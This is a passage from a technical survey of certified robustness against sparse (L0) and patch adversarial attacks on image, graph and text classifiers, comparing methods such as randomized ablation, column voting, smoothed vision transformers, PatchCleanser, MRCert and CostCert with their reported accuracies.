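| 45 | 96.7% | 8 | 11 |
| 65 | 98.1% | 6 | 7 |
| 100 | 98.8% | 4 | 5 |

When few pixels are visible, the base classifier guesses badly and the votes scatter. Showing many pixels makes the votes nearly unanimous but lowers the largest radius that can be certified. On ImageNet, k = 1,000 gave the best median certified radius. Counting only the images certified for the correct class, the median at that setting was 33 pixels, one below the maximum of 34. A defender who cares mainly about those images would do better with a smaller k. At k = 500 their median rose to 63 pixels, but clean accuracy fell from 61% to 53%.

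The blank value must differ from every real colour, including black. Levine and Feizi store each grey value s as the pair (s, 1 − s) and a blank as (0, 0), so black is (0, 1) and white is (1, 0). Colour images get six channels instead of three. Filling the blanks with the dataset's average colour is simpler and worked almost as well. The MNIST median fell from 8 to 7, and the CIFAR-10 median stayed at 7. The average colour is rare in these images, so a network can still distinguish blanks from real pixels.

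On CIFAR-10 the base classifier overfitted, which surprised Levine and Feizi because it hardly ever saw the same ablated image twice. With 75 pixels visible, it labelled 99.3% of ablated training images correctly but only 74.1% of ablated test images. A larger network narrowed the gap by about 1.5 percentage points. Overfitting lowers the vote share on new images and so shrinks the certified radius, but the certificates remain valid.

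Levine and Feizi also attacked their MNIST classifier with a method that needs only its outputs. The median successful attack changed 31 pixels, compared with 9 for an ordinary network and 22 for the best earlier defence. The classifier's real median robustness probably lies between the certified 8 pixels and the measured 31. Part of the gap comes from the proof, which assumes that every copy with a changed pixel is misclassified and could not have certified more than 11 pixels. A stronger attack might close some of the rest by succeeding with fewer changed pixels.

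Bounding the runner-up separately helps here too. If a label has 67% of the vote and the runner-up 10%, the usual rule certifies 5 pixels at k = 25. Comparing the two labels directly lets D reach half the gap between them, which certifies 10. Jia, Wang and colleagues (2020) proved in *Almost Tight L0-norm Certified Robustness of Top-k Predictions against Adversarial Perturbations* that this two-label rule is tight once the vote shares are rounded to multiples of 1/C(d, k), a negligible correction for images. Hammoudeh and Lowd (2023) tested Jia, Wang and colleagues' version of ablation in *Provable Robustness Against a Union of ℓ0 Adversarial Attacks* and found that it raised the median number of certified pixels from 8 to 10 on MNIST and from 7 to 10 on CIFAR-10.

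Jia and colleagues extend the rule to systems that return several labels. To remove the correct label from the top three, an attacker must rank three other labels above it and has to divide the gained votes among them. On ImageNet, the correct label provably stayed in the top three for 69.2% of images under any change to five pixels, compared with 9.0% using a converted L2 certificate.

### Graphs and other sparse data

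*Efficient Robustness Certificates for Discrete Data* (Bojchevski, Klicpera and Günnemann, 2020) removed the need for the four-day computation. At each of the r changed values, a copy has the clean value, the attacker's value or something else. The ratio depends only on how many more times the clean value appears than the attacker's. This difference ranges from −r to r, so 2r + 1 regions are enough for an image of any size. The ImageNet certificate took 2.5 milliseconds to compute and gave the same certified accuracy.

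Bojchevski and colleagues were mainly concerned with graphs, which a computer stores as a long list of ones (links) and zeros (absent links). Nearly all entries are zeros. In a citation network of 2,810 papers, where the average paper has six links, flipping each entry with a probability of 1% adds about 79,000 links, or 28 per paper. They therefore delete links with one probability and add links with a much smaller one. The threat model has separate budgets for the attacker's additions and deletions. The noise depends on the input, which was the flaw in the asymmetric L1 noise of Hong and colleagues, but this certificate accounts for that by comparing the clean input's noise with the noise that the attacked input would receive.

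The budgets for deletions and additions can differ widely. Suppose the noise deletes each 1 with probability 0.8 and adds none. An attacker who deletes r ones does little harm, because the noise would probably have deleted each of them anyway, and the label holds if p exceeds 1 − 0.8^r/2. If the attacker adds r ones, the noise hides the attack only by deleting all of them, and p must exceed 1/(2 × 0.8^r). At p = 0.99, this certifies 17 deletions but only 3 additions.

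Bojchevski and colleagues measured average radii for a graph neural network that sorts papers by topic, under attacks on the list of words recorded for each paper. Each column assumes the attacker makes only that column's kind of change.

| Noise | Deletions certified | Additions certified |
|---|---|---|
| Flip every entry with probability 0.1 | 2.03 | 2.03 |
| Ablation, 20% of entries visible | 2.01 | 2.01 |
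| Delete 60% of ones, add ones at 1% of zeros | 9.99 | 3.38 |
| Delete 80% of ones, add ones at 1% of zeros | 12.65 | 4.94 |
| Delete 80% of ones, add none | 18.66 | 2.14 |

It was harder to certify against attacks on the links themselves, especially added links, because a few false neighbours can outweigh the six real ones. Bojchevski and colleagues conclude that none of the graph networks they tested was really robust to changes in structure.

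### Fixed groups of pixels

An image has too many possible ablated copies to classify them all, so ablation relies on a random sample. Hammoudeh and Lowd avoid sampling, so their certificate has no failure rate. They divide the pixels once into T separate groups and train one small model on each group, so a changed pixel can affect only one model. Each model that switches from the leading label to the runner-up narrows the gap between them by two votes, so the certified radius is half the gap, rounded down. With 115 models, 60 votes for the leader and 31 for the runner-up, the radius is 14 pixels.

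It also covers a broader threat model, in which the attacker may alter up to r features in all the training and test data, but not the training labels. For example, an attacker who controls one sensor in a network can falsify its reading in every training record as well as at test time. Only one model uses that sensor, so the attack still changes at most one vote.

Giving each model every T-th pixel, so that its input is a coarse grid over the whole image, raised certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 by up to 15.6 points over random groups of pixels. A run-off vote, in which all models choose between the top two labels, helps further because it also counts the models that first voted for other labels. The table compares the method with ablation under the rule of Jia and colleagues. The two lower rows are regression tasks, temperature and house prices, in which a prediction counts as correct if it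 falls within a set tolerance.

| Dataset | Partition: median radius (accuracy) | Ablation: median radius (accuracy) | Partition's accuracy at ablation's radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 13 (62.4%) | 10 (64.7%) | 75.0% |
| MNIST | 12 (87.2%) | 10 (93.1%) | 96.1% |
| Weather | 4 (76.1%) | 1 (75.2%) | 85.3% |
| Ames housing | 3 (65.5%) | 1 (67.2%) | 84.6% |

Partitioning does better than ablation in every row of the last column, which gives the fairest comparison. On the two regression tasks it used decision trees while ablation used linear models, but Hammoudeh and Lowd report that it also did better with linear models. Certifying a CIFAR-10 image took 7 milliseconds with partitioning and 5.4 seconds with ablation. Training for partitioning took about ten times as long on one machine, and there are no ImageNet results.

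### Text of varying length

Counting changed positions does not suit text, because one inserted word shifts every later word. *AdaptDel* (Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues, 2025) certifies against edit distance, the number of words an attacker inserts, deletes or substitutes. The method deletes random words from each copy of the text and closes the gaps. If this removes the one word an attacker inserted, the clean text could have produced the same copy.

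If the deletion rate is fixed at 90%, as in the group's earlier method CERT-ED, a copy loses all r substituted words with probability 0.9^r. This probability falls below 1/2 at r = 7, so the radius cannot exceed 6 for a text of any length. Long texts can tolerate more deletion, so AdaptDel keeps about the same number of words, for example 23, from every text of above-average length. In a text of 1,000 words, this means deleting 97.7%, which raises the maximum radius to 29 substitutions.

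An attacker who inserts or deletes words also changes the text's length, and therefore its deletion rate. To account for this, the certification procedure checks every combination of insertions, deletions and substitutions up to the radius, using the deletion rate that each altered text would have. A variant, AdaptDel+, groups texts by length and tunes the number of surviving words for each group on training data.

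| Mean certified radius in words (clean accuracy) | Fixed 90% | AdaptDel | AdaptDel+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp reviews, five ratings | 0.75 (58.6%) | 0.99 (57.0%) | 0.77 (56.2%) |
| IMDB film reviews | 2.35 (88.3%) | 2.86 (88.0%) | 2.77 (88.1%) |
| SpamAssassin emails | 5.03 (97.8%) | 6.25 (97.7%) | 12.35 (96.9%) |
| LUN news reliability | 4.94 (98.2%) | 5.65 (97.9%) | 10.69 (95.1%) |

AdaptDel deletes 90% of a text of average length, so comparing it with the fixed rate isolates the benefit of adapting to length, which is a 14% to 32% larger radius. The doubling under AdaptDel+ comes partly from tuning, which also lets it delete more overall. Plain AdaptDel with a minimum rate of 95% reached a radius of 11.58 words on SpamAssassin at 97.7% accuracy. Huang and colleagues report that the median number of texts covered by a certificate grew by up to 30 orders of magnitude. Each further edit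 multiplies that number by several million, so the increase amounts to about five more words.

Against five existing text attacks, AdaptDel did about as well as the fixed rate. Each of its certificates uses 4,000 copies of the text and holds at 95% confidence. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that edit distance is only a stand-in for preserved meaning. For example, inserting "not" into a film review is a single edit, so a certificate of radius 1 guarantees that the label stays the same even if the insertion reverses the review's meaning.

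## Certifying against patch attacks

A patch attack is an L0 attack whose pixels all lie in one square. Random ablation therefore gives a valid certificate against it, but the certificate also covers attacks on the same number of pixels anywhere in the image, and this unneeded protection lowers accuracy. In the earlier example of a 3 by 3 patch on an 8 by 8 image, four pixels kept at random hit the patch 46% of the time, compared with 25% for a kept 2 by 2 block, because the block's pixels are adjacent and tend to hit or miss it together.

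On CIFAR-10, 25 scattered pixels include part of a 5 by 5 patch 46% of the time. A column 4 pixels wide and 32 high contains 128 pixels, about five times as many, but overlaps the patch only 25% of the time. Levine and Feizi certified 13% of images using scattered pixels and 58% using columns.

### Counting votes over blocks and columns

Their method has five steps.

1. Choose what each copy will show: a block of s by s pixels or a column s pixels wide. Blank the rest, with the same encoding as in random ablation.
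2. Make one copy for every position of the block or column, letting it wrap around the edge. An image h pixels high and w wide has h × w block positions or w column positions.
3. Have the base classifier label every copy, and count the votes.
4. Return the label with the most votes. If labels tie, return the one that comes first in the dataset's list of classes.
5. Certify the label if its lead over every rival is too large for a patch to overturn.

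An m by m patch overlaps m + s − 1 columns, those that start anywhere from s − 1 pixels left of the patch's first column of pixels to its last. It overlaps (m + s − 1)² blocks, because the same count applies in both directions. In the worst case, all the copies it touches switch from the leading class to the same rival class, so the lead must be at least twice the number of copies touched, plus one vote if the rival would win a tie.

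With m = 5, s = 4 and the 32 columns of a CIFAR-10 image, the patch touches 8 columns and the label needs a lead of 16 votes. A vote of 24 to 8 could become a 16 to 16 tie, which is safe only if the leading label comes first in the list. A vote of 25 to 7 is safe regardless of the order.

There are only 32 columns or 1,024 blocks to evaluate, whereas random ablation on MNIST has about 4 × 10⁷³ ways to choose 45 visible pixels. Evaluating every column instead of drawing columns at random raised certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 50.4% to 57.4%. The gain comes partly from removing sampling error and partly from comparing the top class with the actual runner-up.

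Exact counts also make it easy to let the base classifier vote for every label whose score passes a threshold, so that it can abstain or vote for several labels. On MNIST this raised certified accuracy from 22.2% to 53.2%. Many columns of a digit image are entirely black, and a classifier that must output one label gives them an arbitrary one, which adds votes to a competing class. Natural images rarely have such columns, and on CIFAR-10 the gain was under one percentage point.

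Columns gave higher certified accuracy than blocks on both datasets, with 53% against 44% on MNIST and 58% against 56% on CIFAR-10. The CIFAR-10 comparison is close to controlled, because columns of width 4 and blocks of side 12 both overlap the patch in exactly a quarter of the copies and show similar numbers of pixels. The difference must therefore come from how well the base classifier classifies them. A column crosses the full height of the object, while a block may contain only background. Columns are also faster, taking 6 milliseconds per CIFAR-10 image compared with 170 for blocks.

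The main alternative in 2020 was interval bound propagation, which *Certified Defenses for Adversarial Patches* (2020) had adapted to patches. It computes, layer by layer, lower and upper bounds on the value each unit of the network could take under any attack. The table gives certified accuracy, with clean accuracy in brackets.

| Dataset and patch | Interval bound propagation | Columns |
|---|---|---|
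| MNIST, 5 by 5 | 60.4% (92.0%) | 52.4% (96.5%) |
| CIFAR-10, 5 by 5 | 30.3% (47.8%) | 57.6% (83.8%) |
| ImageNet, 42 by 42 | not feasible | 13.9% (44.6%) |

Metzen and Yatsura (2021), in *Efficient Certified Defenses Against Patch Attacks on Image Classifiers*, showed that the required lead was stricter than necessary because it was calculated as if every copy the patch touches had voted for the leader. Suppose the CIFAR-10 vote is 23 to 9, a lead of 14, but every run of eight neighbouring columns contains at least two of the rival's votes. A patch can then take at most six votes from the leader, leaving it 17, while the rival reaches at most 15. Checking each patch location separately typically certifies about three percentage points more images with the same model. They also built a network that produces all its local votes in a single pass. It certified 60% of CIFAR-10 images against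 5 by 5 patches and processed the 10,000 test images in 43 seconds.

### Smoothed vision transformers

A convolutional network processes the blank area of every copy along with the visible strip. A vision transformer cuts the image into square tiles and processes them as a set, with each tile's position attached. *Certified Patch Robustness via Smoothed Vision Transformers* (Salman, Jain and colleagues, 2021) uses a vision transformer as the base classifier and drops every completely blank tile. This hardly changes the accuracy on ablated images, because the remaining tiles keep their positions.

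Their ImageNet photographs are 224 pixels wide, so a 32 by 32 patch covers 2% of the area, the same share as Levine and Feizi's 42 by 42 patch. ViT-S is a small vision transformer and ViT-B is a larger one. The other networks are convolutional.

| Base classifier and column width | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Seconds per 1,024 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, 19 | 51.5% | 18.3% | 149.5 |
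| ViT-S, 19 | 63.5% | 31.6% | 14.0 |
| Wide ResNet-101-2, 19 | 61.4% | 28.1% | 694.5 |
| ViT-B, 19 | 69.3% | 38.3% | 31.5 |
| ViT-B, 37 | 73.2% | 38.2% | 58.7 |
| ViT-B, 19, every tenth column | 68.3% | 36.9% | 3.2 |
| ResNet-50 without defence | 76.1% | none | 0.67 |

The transformer certifies 13 points more than the similarly sized network in the first pair and 10 points more in the second. The ResNet-50 also improves on the 2020 result of 13.9%, and Salman and colleagues attribute this improvement to a better choice of when to stop training.

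Doubling the column width raises the number of columns that the patch touches from 50 to 68, and the required lead from 100 votes to 136 out of 224. The wider columns increase agreement among the votes enough to offset this, and clean accuracy rises by four points. Using every tenth column makes the defence ten times faster and lowers certified accuracy only slightly against this patch. Against a 1% patch, certified accuracy falls by seven points, because either patch can touch the same number of the sparser columns.

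### Covering the patch with masks

A column 19 pixels wide shows the classifier about 8% of a photograph, while masking defences hide about that much and show the rest. *PatchCleanser* (Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2021) slides a mask over the image so that at least one mask position completely covers the patch, wherever it is. If the mask moves in steps of s pixels, its side must be at least m + s − 1 pixels to cover a patch of side m. For a 32-pixel patch on a 224-pixel image, using six positions in each direction requires steps of 33 pixels and a mask of side 64. That makes 36 masks, each hiding 8% of the image.

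Suppose a patch on a photograph of a dog makes the network classify it as "cat". The copy whose mask covers the patch is still labeled "dog", but the attacker controls the labels of the other copies and can change one of them to "fox". One round of masking therefore cannot show whether "dog" or "fox" is correct, so PatchCleanser runs a second. For each copy whose label differs from the majority, it keeps the first mask and adds every possible second mask in turn.

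- If the first mask covers the patch, the second masks only hide more of a clean image, and the label stays "dog". PatchCleanser returns it.
- If the first mask misses the patch, one of the second masks covers it and the label changes. PatchCleanser discards "fox".

If no minority label survives, the defense returns the majority label. The proof requires the network to give the correct label under every pair of masks, and the defender checks this condition on the clean image. PatchCleanser met it on 62.1% of ImageNet photographs for a 2% patch, with 83.9% clean accuracy. Both figures are far above those of the smoothed transformers, because the classifier receives nearly the whole image.

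A single round of masking is enough for a weaker guarantee, certified detection. If the clean image keeps its label under every mask, an attack that changes the label must make some predictions disagree, and the system can raise an alarm. However, the system does not recover the right label, and an attacker can trigger the alarm at will. Xiang and colleagues point out that detection alone may be useless in a driverless car with no human to take over. Certified accuracies for detection and recovery are therefore not comparable.

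In *CertMask*, Lyu, Lin and colleagues (2025) claim to recover the correct label from a single round of masking. Their masks cover every possible patch location k times, and if the labels disagree, the system returns a label that appears exactly k times. They report 75.5% certified accuracy on ImageNet for a 2% patch. But their proofs concern only where to place the masks, and the labeling rule can fail. With k = 1, an attacker can leave the label "dog" on one masked copy, put "fox" on another and "cat" on the rest, so that two labels appear exactly once. With k = 6, the attacker can create the same ambiguity by putting "fox" on six copies. A photograph of a fox with a patch elsewhere could produce identical labels, so no rule that uses only one round of labels can be right in both cases. The 75.5% is therefore not an established recovery figure, and agreement among copies with one mask each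 would support only detection.

### Images that already carry a patch

PatchCleanser's certificate applies to a clean test image whose correct label the defender knows. A deployed system receives an image that may already carry a patch, and its operator may want proof that the returned label matches the clean image's.

Voting can provide this. If the votes on the received image have a large enough lead, no change inside one patch can alter the label, including restoring the original pixels. But the attack may already have reduced the lead, so the clean image needs twice the usual lead for every attacked version to be certified. For a 32-pixel patch and columns of width 19, that is a lead of about 200 out of 224 votes.

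Ordinary masking cannot certify an attacked image whose label has changed. It requires every masked copy to have the same label as the unmasked image, and the copy whose mask covers the patch always has a different one. *MRCert* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2026) solves this problem with more masks. If two masks can change the label of the received image, MRCert searches for a single mask that gives a label no two further masks can change, and returns that label. It certifies the label if three further masks cannot change it either. The extra masks account for the patch already present and for another change on top of it. If a clean image keeps its label under every choice of four masks, it is "round-trip certified", which means that MRCert will recover and certify the label of every version of it with one patch.

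The table compares the methods on clean ImageNet photographs with a 32 by 32 patch. VOT is a recent voting defence. *PatchCURE* (2023) builds on PatchCleanser and can save computation by applying the masks to a network's intermediate features.

| Method | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Round-trip certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smoothed ViT-B (votes) | 69.3% | 38.3% | not reported |
| VOT (votes) | 71.4% | 41.2% | 12.1% |
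| PatchCleanser (masks) | 83.9% | 62.1% | impossible |
| PatchCURE (masks) | 81.4% | 53.4% | impossible |
| MRCert (masks) | 81.3% | 39.5% | 15.6% |

Providing the additional certificate lowers MRCert's ordinary certified accuracy to 14 points below PatchCURE's. With a 16-pixel patch, the gap is smaller (57.8% for MRCert and 63.5% for PatchCURE), and MRCert's round-trip figure is 38.7%.

Zhou and colleagues also attacked 500 ImageNet photographs. With 32-pixel patches, the undefended network misclassified all of them. PatchCURE returned the right label for 62.2% but could certify none of them, while MRCert returned the right label for 49.0% and certified 24.8%. With 16-pixel patches, MRCert certified the right label for 35.1% of the images that had fooled the undefended network. PatchCURE is therefore better for an operator who only wants correct answers, while MRCert suits one who must know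 which answers to trust, provided that no received image has more than one patch.

### Keeping the right label among the top k

Some systems show several suggestions, such as a shopping app that identifies a product from a photograph. In *Scalable and Precise Patch Robustness Certification for Deep Learning Models*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025) present CostCert, which uses votes over columns to certify that the correct label stays among the first k. Masking does not extend to this task because its proof relies on all masked copies agreeing on one label.

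Earlier methods compared the correct label with each rival separately. Suppose that 17 copies give 9 votes to "panda", 4 to "dog" and 4 to "cat", and that a patch can touch three of the copies that voted "panda". The attacker could cut "panda" to 6 votes and raise either rival to 7, so separate comparisons guarantee "panda" only third place. But the attacker can change only three votes, and would need to change four to bring both rivals level with "panda". CostCert computes this minimum number of votes for every patch location, and here it guarantees second place. Jia and colleagues' top-k rule for L0 attacks similarly divides the attacker's votes among the rivals.

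The next table gives certified accuracy on ImageNet for a 32 by 32 patch, with clean accuracy in brackets. All three methods use the same vision transformer. PatchGuard is an older defence that also discards suspicious votes.

| | Top 1 | Top 3 | Top 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate comparisons | 41.0% (70.3%) | 49.8% (84.2%) | 52.1% (87.7%) |
| PatchGuard | 43.5% (68.9%) | 57.1% (82.0%) | 62.2% (85.1%) |
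| CostCert | 41.0% (70.3%) | 59.4% (84.2%) | 66.4% (87.7%) |

The advantage grows with patch size. A 96-pixel patch touches 114 of the 224 columns, more than half, so even a unanimous vote cannot certify that the correct label ranks first. But if the vote was unanimous, the correct label keeps 110 votes, and the attacker's 114 can lift only one rival to that level, so the label stays in the top two. At this patch size, PatchGuard certified no images, while CostCert certified between 30% and 57%, depending on the dataset and on whether k was 5 or 10.

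### Attacks outside the assumed square

All these defences need an upper limit on the patch size. A voting defence can derive it from the winning label's lead. On CIFAR-10 with columns of width 4, a unanimous vote certifies against square patches of up to 12 by 12 pixels. Levine and Feizi found that the best column width did not depend on the patch size, so one model can serve for several sizes. Masks have a fixed size, and the proof fails for any patch too large for them to cover, but larger masks hide more of the object. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2023) report in *Architecture-agnostic Iterative Black-box Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches* that PatchCleanser's certified accuracy on ImageNet falls to 20.5% for a patch of 112 by 112 pixels, a quarter of the image. They propose to estimate the patch size by shrinking the masks until the labels become inconsistent. This assumes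 that any visible pixel of the patch is enough to fool the classifier. An attacker could design a patch that works only when most of it is visible, which would make the estimate too small.

The patch's shape matters most for columns. A column certificate for a 5 by 5 patch covers any change within five neighbouring columns, over the full height of the image. If the attacker arranges the same 25 pixels in a horizontal strip, it touches 28 of the 32 columns, and no vote can certify the image. Blocks of side 12 are less sensitive. The strip touches 37.5% of them, so a label with slightly more than 88% of the votes would still be safe. Masks cover any shape that fits inside the assumed square, and Xiang and colleagues also analyse sets of masks for rectangles of different proportions.

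Two separate 5 by 5 patches can touch 16 of the 32 columns, enough to turn a unanimous vote into a tie. A masking defence can recover from two patches only if the label stays the same with four masks applied at once. Zhou and colleagues report that neither VOT nor PatchCURE can certify any 224 by 224 image against two patches of 48 by 48 pixels. *Filtered-ViT* (2025) raises the same objection for medical images, where artefacts may be irregular, overlapping or spread over several regions.

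The certificates do not apply to small changes across the whole image, because these alter every column and every masked copy. When Levine and Feizi attacked their CIFAR-10 model this way, it was somewhat less accurate than an undefended network.
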